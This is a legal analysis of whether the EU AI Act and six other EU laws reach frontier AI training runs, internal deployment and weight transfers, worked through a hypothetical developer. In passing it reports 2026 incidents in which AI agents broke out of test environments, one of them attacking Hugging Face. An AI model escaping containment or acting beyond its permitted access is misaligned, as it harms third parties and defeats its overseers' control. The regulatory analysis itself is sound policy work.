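# Other EU laws that could reach frontier AI activity outside the AI Act

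## Training runs, internal systems and weight transfers outside the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since. Most of them bind a company when it puts an AI product on the EU market or first uses an AI system in the Union. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also train models, run them internally for months and copy them between data centres in different countries. Much of this happens before or apart from either event, and some of it may fall outside the Act. Other EU laws, on personal data, exports, cybersecurity, product liability or foreign investment, are triggered by different events and may apply where the AI Act does not. Lawyers have not settled how far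 the AI Act covers systems that a company builds and keeps, so it is unclear how much is left to these other laws.

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. A program feeds text, images or code through a neural network, measures the error in the network's predictions, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside the network, called weights. When the run ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored as files, and anyone who has those files and the model's code can run the model without repeating the training. A weight transfer means copying the files to another site, company or country, or making them accessible from there. Regulators measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and the AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 operations.

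An AI system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface, tools and permissions. An internal system is one that only its developer uses. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, Apollo Research, 2025, revised 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Internal versions can also differ from what customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often run models internally without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and may let these models change experimental code or launch training runs.

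An EU regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own law, so details differ from country to country. The AI Act and the data protection law, the GDPR, are regulations; the cybersecurity law NIS2 and the new product liability law are directives. Both kinds of law apply only when their trigger is present, however dangerous the activity is. A trigger is an event or fact such as a sale, an export or the use of personal data.

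### Developer D

Developer D is a hypothetical US company with an Irish subsidiary. It rents a computing cluster in France and trains a general-purpose model there on text scraped from the web, using more than 10^25 operations. D does not offer the model to customers. D's staff in California and Dublin use it internally in a system that writes software and helps prepare D's next model. D copies the weights from France to the United States and gives another copy to a partner company in the United Arab Emirates.

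### The events that bring the Act into play

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the Union market or put one into service there. For general-purpose models, the provision mentions only placing on the market.

The AI Act defines placing on the market as the first making available of a system or model on the Union market (Article 3(9)). Making available means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free (Article 3(10)). Putting into service applies only to systems and means supplying one to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" (Article 3(11)). A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, and Article 2(1)(c) covers providers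 and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the Union.

None of these triggers depends on where the computation happens, so having D's cluster in France does not bring the training run under the Act. Copying weights out of the Union is not a trigger either.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

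### Duties that reach back into training

The AI Act does apply during training if the model is going to be placed on the market. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission adds in its published questions and answers on the Act that a provider can try to rebut this presumption and that the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

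Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers have to reserve computing capacity well ahead, so they can usually know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, and the notice may be due during the run.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Systemic risks include those that arise from development. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. As Pistillo quotes it, the Code requires signatories to assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before marketing, and allows them to continue developing the model only if they judge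 its systemic risks acceptable. Read literally, this would require a signatory that found an unacceptable risk halfway through a training run to fix it or stop. Fines for breaching the model rules go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

All of these duties fall on a "provider". Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service. A company that trains a model above the threshold but neither markets it nor puts a system into service is not a provider, so on the wording of the Act it has nothing to notify. Pistillo warns against confusing the question of what duties a developer has while training a model that the Act covers with the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

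### The case for covering internal use

On that latter question, Pistillo finds four ways the Act can apply, and for D most of them depend on its Dublin office. One is that D makes an AI system available to its own staff in Ireland, and Article 3(11) counts supply for own use in the Union as putting into service. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. This route needs the least interpretation of the four, although the Act defines neither "supply" nor "in the Union".

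He also draws on other EU product rules to consider a reading of "placing on the market" broad enough to include a developer's use of a system in its own business. He has doubts about this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

The remaining routes do not depend on supply. Under Article 2(1)(b), the Irish subsidiary is a deployer in the Union as soon as it uses the system, even if engineers in California built all of it. Under Article 2(1)(c), D could be covered if staff in California ran the system and sent the resulting research to Irish colleagues who then worked with it, even if nobody in Dublin used the system itself.

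Being within scope has little effect on a company, though, unless a duty comes with it. The Commission says developers can build and use most AI systems without additional obligations under the Act. The heavier duties for systems concern prohibited practices and listed high-risk uses. A tool that sorted D's job applicants would be on the list, but an assistant that writes code and runs experiments ordinarily would not. The rules that matter to a frontier developer are those on models, which apply only once a model is placed on the market. The dispute is therefore about whether a model that D keeps to itself can count as placed on the market.

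Pistillo's answer rests on Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs before the Act's articles in which the legislature gives its reasons. The recital treats a model as "placed on the market" when its provider integrates it into its own AI system and markets that system or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that a model is of little use to D's engineers without an interface, access to D's code and permission to run experiments, and that adding these makes it part of a system. On his reading, D puts that system into service when it opens it to its Dublin staff, so the model counts as placed on the market too. Only a model that nobody has built into a working system would stay outside the Act. His example of integration is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which Google DeepMind combined its Gemini models with other software. Google used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the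 training of the Gemini models themselves.

Pistillo has grown more confident in this argument. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the first version, lists the missing trigger for models among three grounds for objection. In the revision, he discusses it under the arguments in favour. He adds that if internal general-purpose models and the systems around them were exempt, the Act would apply to a company's weaker internal tools but not to its strongest. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude from Recital 97 that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies, but they call the key boundaries untested.

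The first of two difficulties with relying on Recital 97 is that it is a recital. Pistillo cites judgments of the EU's Court of Justice under which a recital cannot depart from the articles, and uses them to reject a wide research exemption that might be drawn from Recital 109. D's lawyers could use the same principle against him, because Article 2(1)(a) makes placing on the market the only trigger for models. His best reply is that Recital 97 adds no trigger and only explains what "placing on the market" means, which is allowed under another judgment he cites that lets a recital clarify a rule.

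The second difficulty is another sentence in the same recital, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. Under it, the obligations for models do not apply where a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and where the rights of natural persons are not affected. This is the best textual support for the view that internal use is not covered, but the sentence would be unnecessary if internal use could never count as placing a model on the market. The more natural inference is that the obligations apply to some internal uses but not others.

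D's position is arguable. Preparing the next commercial model may be "essential for providing a product", or it may be too remote from any customer to count. If D's staff also used the model to process users' personal data, the condition on people's rights could by itself make the duties apply again.

### The research and testing exclusions

The exclusion for scientific research is a smaller problem for Pistillo's position than it seems, at least for a company like D. Article 2(6) covers only systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research, so a general-purpose model that also writes D's production software does not qualify. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market.

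The Act does not say where scientific research ends and product development begins. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, which has separate rules for scientific and product-oriented research. Scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, while product-oriented research may go up to full-scale production. He derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training models to have a known flaw so that researchers can study it would count as scientific, as would building small models whose inner workings are readable. Work on using the company's processors more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

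Pistillo admits that the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and much general research ends up in the next product anyway. A comparison with the GDPR would suit developers better, because its Recital 159 counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Even under that broader meaning, Article 2(6) would still require scientific research and development to be the "sole" purpose. The exclusion refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether a purpose-built research system could escape the Act when the model inside it is a general-purpose one. D might try this by splitting its research tool from its coding tool.

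Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model is marketed or put into service, and that internal use can itself count as putting it into service. He is replying to the objection that the article exempts everything a developer does, including testing, until it releases a model to the public. On his reading, the exemption ends when the developer's staff start to rely on the system. This is persuasive on the wording, but it also means that planning, pre-training (the main run on large amounts of data) and later fine-tuning may all be outside the Act as long as nobody has used the resulting model for work. Pistillo considers it unclear how many of these stages Article 2(8) exempts.

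### The Commission's statements and its first requests

The Commission's statements support both sides. According to its questions and answers page, the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service or uses one in the EU, which supports the broad reading. But according to the same page, the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a system or model is "released on the market", with no mention of internal service. Pistillo also cites Commission guidelines on general-purpose models that list a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing a model on the market. That example has to be read together with the limit in Recital 97, so it supports the middle position better than full coverage.

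In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her remark fits models intended for the market but leaves unclear how the rules treat a model that is never placed on it.

The 2026 amendments do not seem to change this point. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an annotated copy of the reasons behind Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, presents the changes as later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new high-risk dates as 2 December 2027 and, for systems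 built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. The amendment that matters for D concerns supervision. Recital 31 of the omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same undertaking, and over deployers within that undertaking. If the Act covers D's internal system at all, the AI Office, not an Irish authority, would therefore normally supervise D and its Irish subsidiary.

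The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first information requests the same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how models are monitored once they are on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the date of 24 August in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is more likely.

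It is somewhat unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq also describes simple requests that a company may leave unanswered, but those concern AI systems. Requests about models fall under Article 91, which obliges the provider to supply what the Commission has requested, so the title probably changes little.

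The requests do not settle whether the Act applies to internal use, because they concern providers' compliance with Articles 53 and 55 and so presuppose that the recipient is a provider. (Article 53 contains the documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models.) The requests followed incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments. The Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were involved and whether these were available in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise. Coverage would depend partly on availability in the EU. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the AI Office had presented a review of technical developments that included the automation of AI research.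 The AI Office is evidently watching what happens inside these companies, but Pistillo still calls the Act's application to internal use an open question in the 2026 revision of his paper.

### What stays outside on each reading

On Pistillo's broad reading, the Act applies when a developer puts an internal system into service in the Union, and the model inside that system counts as placed on the market. On the narrow reading, the duties for models begin only when a developer supplies the model to someone else on the Union market. Even on the narrow reading, the words "own use" make it hard to exclude internal systems from the Act entirely, but D would have few significant duties.

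| What D does | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model in France | Outside until the system goes into service in the Union; the model duties then apply, including those on development risk | Outside |
| Uses the system in Dublin | Inside, with the model duties, unless the limit in Recital 97 for purely internal processes applies | System arguably inside, with few duties; no model duties |
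| Uses the system in California | Inside if staff in Dublin use the output | No model duties |
| Copies the weights to the United States | No trigger | No trigger |
| Gives the weights to the partner in the UAE | No trigger | No trigger |

The last two rows have the same result because the Act has no rule on exports. If D's model is covered, Article 55 requires D to protect the weights from theft, but not to get permission before transferring them. The Commission's strongest powers, which are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, also fit this situation poorly, because a recall from the market achieves little if D never placed the model on it.

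D could also easily escape the broad reading. If it cut off Dublin's access and kept the system's output out of the Union, the whole project would fall outside the Act, including a training run in France above the 10^25 threshold. The AI Office might not notice because, as Kwon and Casper observe, the detailed Model Report that the Code of Practice requires is due only when a provider places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents after they happened.

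## Three views on whether other EU laws fill the gap

If D keeps its Dublin staff away from the system and its output, it can train a model in France and give the weights to its partner in the United Arab Emirates without coming under the AI Act. Six other sets of EU rules might still apply. The GDPR governs the use of personal data. NIS2 requires organisations in certain sectors to manage cybersecurity risks, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products. The Dual-Use Regulation controls exports of items with both civil and military uses, and investment screening lets governments examine foreign investments in EU companies.

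Officials, researchers and lawyers have given roughly three answers to whether such laws are enough. Few of them were discussing all six laws, and most were discussing either the AI Act itself or AI products already in use. Each view therefore combines arguments that were each about only one law or a few, and someone who makes one of these arguments might not accept the rest.

### Existing laws are enough if authorities combine them

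Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, comes closest to this view. In May 2026, when the Commission was discussing access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, he said the EU "was right to pass the legislation that we have currently in place". He named the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October he called the AI rules "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* In the same article, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that EU cybersecurity and data protection laws also counter these risks, although he thinks the liability rules have gaps.

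*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties of companies that provide AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It covers the AI Act and eight other EU instruments, including the GDPR, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. In its analysis, which laws apply depends mainly on what an agent does, in which field, and whose rights it affects, and little on its internal design. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, comes under both the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the AI Act's high-risk rules. One that writes and deploys code can come under the Cyber Resilience Act if the code ends up in a product.

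Nannini and colleagues wrote for providers entering the EU market, but a supporter of the first view can apply the same method to D. The scraped text contains personal data, sending the weights to the UAE may be an export, and D has a subsidiary and a cluster in the Union. D could arrange its affairs to avoid one of these laws, but avoiding all of them might mean giving up most of its European operations. Most of the laws do not depend on how a model works, so they should stay relevant as models change. Some also give authorities strong powers. Under the GDPR, for example, authorities can ban a use of personal data and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

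The Commission has already used a law other than the AI Act against an AI product. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after sexually explicit images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam draws on the early enforcement of the GDPR and NIS2 and expects the AI Act to lead to more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

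Both examples concern systems that people outside the company use or can see. The images on X were public, whereas the Commission would have nothing public to examine from D's internal system. A single point of contact with the EU also triggers only the law that covers it, and that law may have little to do with what makes D's model dangerous.

Existing rules might reach further if their terms are read broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed EU and US texts on AI and found that "deploy" and similar terms could cover a developer's own use in most cases. Several bills in the US Congress expressly treat a company that uses AI internally as a deployer, and Colorado's AI Act defines "deploy" as use. A Texas bill defines it as "put into effect or commercialize", which implies that deployment need not be commercial. For the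 AI Act, the paper relies on supply for "own use" and treats models like systems, a weak point that Pistillo later tried to repair with Recital 97.

The survey provides a way of reading laws that can be used to argue for the first view, but it covers only texts about AI, so it provides no evidence about the six laws in question. Stix and colleagues add that they "do not advocate for an extensive or creative interpretation".

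### Existing laws reach only the edges

Kwon and Casper provide the best argument for the second view, although they do not discuss any of the six laws. They compared how the AI Act and its Code of Practice treat internal systems with how three American texts do: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). They looked for unclear scope, assessments that fall behind constantly changing systems, and facts that regulators cannot discover for themselves. They found all three problems in all four frameworks.

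| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess or report again? | What do regulators receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but the boundaries are untested | When capabilities change materially, in the provider's own judgment | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" internal use has no definition | Every quarter, and after changes that meet the developer's own criteria | Confidential risk summaries, and incident reports within 15 days |
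| RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models with a link to New York | As in California | Confidential risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of large developers |
| AIREA | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on deployment applies only to outside release | The bill provides for annual updates to Congress but assumes a single moment of deployment | Code, data and weights on request, if the regulator knows whom to ask |

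The middle column matters because an internal system has no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can fine-tune it every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. A regulator might receive one summary in January and another in April, while the system changed substantially between them through steps the developer considered individually too small to report.

Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps to assumptions that lawmakers borrowed from product regulation, chiefly that development ends before deployment begins and that the danger comes from use outside the company. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive are product laws and largely share these assumptions. The GDPR and export controls do not depend on a sale, so this part of the criticism does not apply to them. The information problem still applies, because a data protection or export authority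 also has to know what D is doing before it can act.

Supporters of the second view can add that lawmakers wrote each of the six laws for a different harm. The GDPR requires an assessment before some risky uses of personal data, but the assessment concerns how those uses could affect people's rights. None of the six requires D to assess, before training starts, whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

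Other dangerous industries do face checks at that stage. Stix and colleagues found that companies working with biological agents, new chemicals or new pesticides often need a permit before they test or use them, long before any sale. To get one, they must show that the work is safe. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical in the United States, for example, must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency that it presents no unreasonable risk. Stix and colleagues deliberately chose cases where governments supervise products before marketing, so the comparison shows that such rules can work but not that every dangerous industry has them.

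Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, warn of "legislative gaps" after the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules. According to The New Indian Express, they argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the AI Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

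In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to such incidents but that a Commission official takes the same position as Regnier. The exclusion for pre-market testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is hard to describe as such a test. The specialists' reading therefore seems better for a model not yet on the market. Even if Regnier is right, D's training run would stay out of reach until something went wrong.

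### The gap is deliberate

On the third view, lawmakers knew that developers test models before selling them and chose to exclude that work from the AI Act in Article 2(8). An authority that used data protection or export law to supervise training would then be undoing that choice.

The writers closest to this position discuss the burdens of the AI Act rather than training runs as such. The law firm Slaughter and May describes an "open-ended risk" for companies outside the EU in *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI providers. It points out that a single piece of AI-generated content, made in the United States and shared on social media in Europe, could bring the original provider within the Act. The firm expects that some providers may delay features or withhold them from Europe, partly because running a separate version of a model for each region takes so much computing power.

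Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for the think tank CERRE, worry about duplicated compliance work. They suggest that it can be useful for the law to give one company the main responsibility for a product before it reaches the market. They also call for more guidance to reduce legal uncertainty. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, though the opinions are the authors' own. Even Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight, accept that badly written rules could discourage useful experiments.

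Nobody in this group shows that developers would move their training out of Europe. Slaughter and May's prediction is about products, and a company that withholds a product loses customers. D would lose much less by renting a computing cluster outside Europe, so the threat to leave is arguably more credible for training than for sales.

The complaint about duplicate duties is harder to use in support of the third view. Slaughter and May says that employment, insurance and credit already have mature rules, and asks whether the AI Act's extra protections "justify the additional compliance burden" there. That argument assumes that the older laws work, which is the first view. The firm also finds the AI Act too narrow in places, because a specialised model, or one trained below the computing threshold, could have "significant disruptive capabilities" and still fall outside the rules on systemic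 risk.

The text of Article 2(8) weakens the appeal to the legislature's intentions. The exclusion applies only to the AI Act, and the next sentence requires the excluded research to comply with applicable EU law, so lawmakers evidently expected other laws to apply. A defender of the third view can accept this and object only to stretching those laws, for instance by treating model weights as personal data or as an item on the export control list. The question is then which readings of each law are ordinary and which are stretched.

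### Four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about what triggers each law. D will almost inevitably collect personal data if it scrapes the web, but it can train a model without selling a product, exporting anything or taking foreign investment into an EU company. Supporters of the first view point to the laws that D would still trigger. Their critics question whether the triggers have any connection with the danger. If D could train an equally capable model on text without personal data, the GDPR would no longer apply to the training, even though the model would be no safer.

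The laws differ in how far they reach developers outside the EU. Some of the six apply to a product or people's data across borders, while the export rules mainly concern what leaves the Union. A wide reach supports the first view, but it also creates the open-ended risk that Slaughter and May describes. The Commission has tried to limit that risk under the AI Act's transparency rules, where "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger the duties. The firm doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use to show that a use was unauthorised.

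Authorities may not learn of the activity unless the companies report it. Commission officials knew about the summer's hacking incidents before the public did because OpenAI and Anthropic had told them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three cases by going through more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. An outside authority had no comparable records to search. In May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still had no access to the company's Mythos model.

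The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, but Help Net Security says it is meant for people connected to providers of general-purpose models or of systems within the Office's remit, and D may be neither kind of provider. Kwon and Casper describe the underlying problem as circular, because a regulator needs to know a system's computing power, capabilities and uses to show that a law applies, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. New York's register of developers helps a little, though it does not show which internal systems they run. The other EU laws could provide more information through complaints, incident reports and licence applications, if someone recognises that one is due.

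The last question is whether the authorities could stop the activity before it does harm. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answer to an information request is unsatisfactory. But it sent its first requests more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and Benifei thinks its roughly 125 staff are too few for the task. Product liability claims come after the damage, and a data protection authority would normally need to investigate before banning anything. Export and investment authorities can refuse permission in advance, but only for a transfer or an acquisition, so D could carry on training.

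## Whether internal use counts as marketing under EU product law

Two of the six laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, are product laws. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that a company makes available on the EU market. The directive also covers some products that go into use without reaching the market. D has no customers for its model, so either law can apply only if D's own use, or a transfer within its corporate group, counts as making the model available on the market or, under the directive, as putting it into use.

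### Why product law starts at the market

The EU regulates products largely so that they can move freely between member states. If each country had its own safety rules for toys or lifts, a manufacturer might have to build a different version for each. EU rules replace these with a single set of requirements, and member states may not obstruct products that meet them. The Product Liability Directive has a similar purpose. Its legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. A product that its maker keeps has less effect on trade, and most product laws do not cover it unless lawmakers had another reason to include it, such as worker safety.

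These laws share terms that the European Commission explains in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). "Making available on the market" means commercial supply within the Union, even free of charge, much as in the AI Act. "Placing on the market" is again the first such supply. "Putting into service" is the first use in the Union by the end user for the intended purpose. Only some laws use this last concept, including those on lifts, machinery and medical devices, and it lets them cover a product that nobody has supplied to anyone.

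The Guide is not binding, but the law firm Cooley (2022) says the national authorities that check products rely on it heavily. The 2022 edition was still the latest in November 2025, according to Baker McKenzie.

The Commission calls placing on the market the most decisive moment for these rules. By then the manufacturer must have assessed the risks, compiled the technical file, declared that the product conforms and affixed the CE marking. The rules generally don't cover what the end user later does with the product, although authorities can still order a recall. They are written for a finished product that is about to leave its maker. D's internal system may never reach that point, because D can keep changing it.

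### What supply requires

Making a product available requires a written or oral offer or agreement between at least two legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a finished product. The European Commission gives sale, loan, hire, leasing and gift as examples, and says that physical handover is not required. Transferring intellectual property rights does not count, so a bare copyright licence would not amount to supplying a model, but giving someone a copy of the weights to keep and run probably would.

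The Commission also says that a company does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the particular law covers own use. The same applies to making a product in a member state for export and to transferring pre-production units for testing. Stock that the manufacturer has not yet supplied is not on the market either, so a finished set of weights lying unused on the French cluster would not count.

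The Commission kept the own-use exclusion, which seems to decide D's case, but Cooley points out that an example in the same document appears to conflict with it. In the example, a computer manufacturer supplies some of the PCs it produces to its own employees, and the Commission concludes that it has placed them on the market. If the example applied generally, D would place its system on the market by giving it to its engineers in Dublin.

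The two can be consistent if the test is what the manufacturer made the product for. The PCs seem to have been made for sale, with a few diverted to staff, whereas D built its system for its own use. If supply to employees always counted as marketing, the exclusion would also have almost no effect for companies, because a company can use a product only through its staff. Elsewhere in the Guide, the Commission says that an employer who provides a product for employees to use puts it into service, which is a separate event from marketing it.

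A court could also disregard the PC example. Noerr, another law firm, objects that the Commission claims legislative powers it does not have when it widens legal definitions in what it calls guidance. Noerr was referring to online sales, but the objection applies equally to the PC example.

Transfers within a group are harder to classify. D's Irish subsidiary is a legal person separate from its American parent, so an agreement between them can meet the requirement of two persons despite their common ownership. In another of the European Commission's examples, a manufacturer places toys on the market when it sends them to its own distribution branch. But those toys are on their way to customers, whereas the Irish subsidiary would be the end user. The Commission gives no example of a group company that receives a product only to use it.

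The Court of Justice considered a similar transfer in *O'Byrne v Sanofi Pasteur* (2006). A French manufacturer had sent a vaccine to its wholly owned British subsidiary, and the Court had to decide when the manufacturer had put the vaccine "into circulation" under the original Product Liability Directive of 1985. It told national courts to examine whether the two companies were so closely linked that the subsidiary was really part of the producer. If so, the transfer did not put the vaccine into circulation. D's engineers in Dublin help prepare its next model, so D could argue that the subsidiary takes part in production and the weights have never left the producer. The argument would be weaker for a subsidiary that only did D's accounts.

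### How particular laws treat a maker's own use

| Law | Trigger | Maker's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Making available on the market | Outside |
| Product Liability Directive | Placing on the market or putting into service | Inside, if the first use is in the Union and commercial |
| Machinery Regulation | Placing on the market or putting into service | Inside |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Placing on the market or putting into service | Inside for health institutions, with lighter duties |
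| AI Act, systems | Placing on the market or putting into service | Inside, if the use is in the Union |
| AI Act, models | Placing on the market | Disputed |

According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the Act applies only to hardware or software products that are made available on the market and whose expected use involves a data connection. The compliance firm IBF Solutions reports that, under the FAQs, products a company makes and uses internally, such as its own test benches, are in principle outside the Act.

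The Commission took a similar position on software in guidance it adopted in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of that guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software only if users download, install or otherwise receive it to operate on their side. Software that runs remotely is usually not covered. A manufacturer's internal systems, such as its pipelines for testing and releasing code, do not count as part of its product's remote data processing. If D sold an ordinary program that its AI system had helped to write, the AI system would not normally become part of that product.

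The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Article 4(9) defines putting into service as the first commercial use in the Union of a product not yet placed on the market. Under Article 4(10)(c), anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer. Software is a product under the directive, and under Recital 13 this includes AI systems and software used over a network.

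Article 11(1)(a) gives a manufacturer a complete defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If someone sued D, D would have to show that nobody had used the system commercially in the Union, and its own access logs might be evidence that someone had. D should keep the defence if it only tested the model before anyone relied on it, but would probably lose it if people in Dublin had used the model for a few weeks of ordinary work.

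D's lawyers might reply that the concept of putting into service matters only for products whose own safety rules use it, since Recital 26 qualifies the concept with "where relevant" and gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples. This reply seems weak, because the definition in Article 4(9) has no such limit and the AI Act uses the concept for AI systems anyway.

Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces an older directive in January 2027. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that builds machinery and puts it into service for its own use. A factory that builds a press for its own production line must therefore meet the same safety requirements as a company that sells presses, which makes sense because the press can injure workers either way. Machinery designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories is exempt. The European Commission says that the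 rules for measuring instruments and civil explosives also cover own use. It explains that own-use rules do not apply to a private person who occasionally makes something outside a business.

Hospitals also build devices, including software, for their own use. Article 5(4) of the Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, treats devices made and used within health institutions as put into service. Article 5(5), as adopted in 2017, exempts the hospital from most of the regulation on several conditions. The device must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The hospital must not transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale, and must justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs. A hospital that writes and uses its own diagnostic program is therefore regulated even if it doesn't sell the program, although its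 duties are lighter than a manufacturer's.

### Reading own use into laws that do not mention it

These laws show that EU product law can cover products that never leave their maker. Their implications are less clear for laws that do not mention a maker's own use of its product, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, and for the AI Act's rules on models.

Pistillo tries to use one such precedent to widen the meaning of "placing on the market". The EU's Deforestation Regulation, which covers goods such as timber, coffee and cocoa, defines commercial activity to include "use in the business of the operator or trader itself". Under the AI Act, placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but the Act does not define that phrase. Pistillo reasons that a commercial activity need not involve a sale, since supply can be free of charge, and that a company using a system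 to improve its own work is also acting commercially.

That reading of "commercial" is reasonable, but D must still have supplied the system to someone, even if for free. Pistillo also notes that the AI Act's definition of putting into service refers to use "in the Union", while its definition of making available refers to use "on the Union market". If the first phrase covers use by a company's own staff, the second presumably requires something more.

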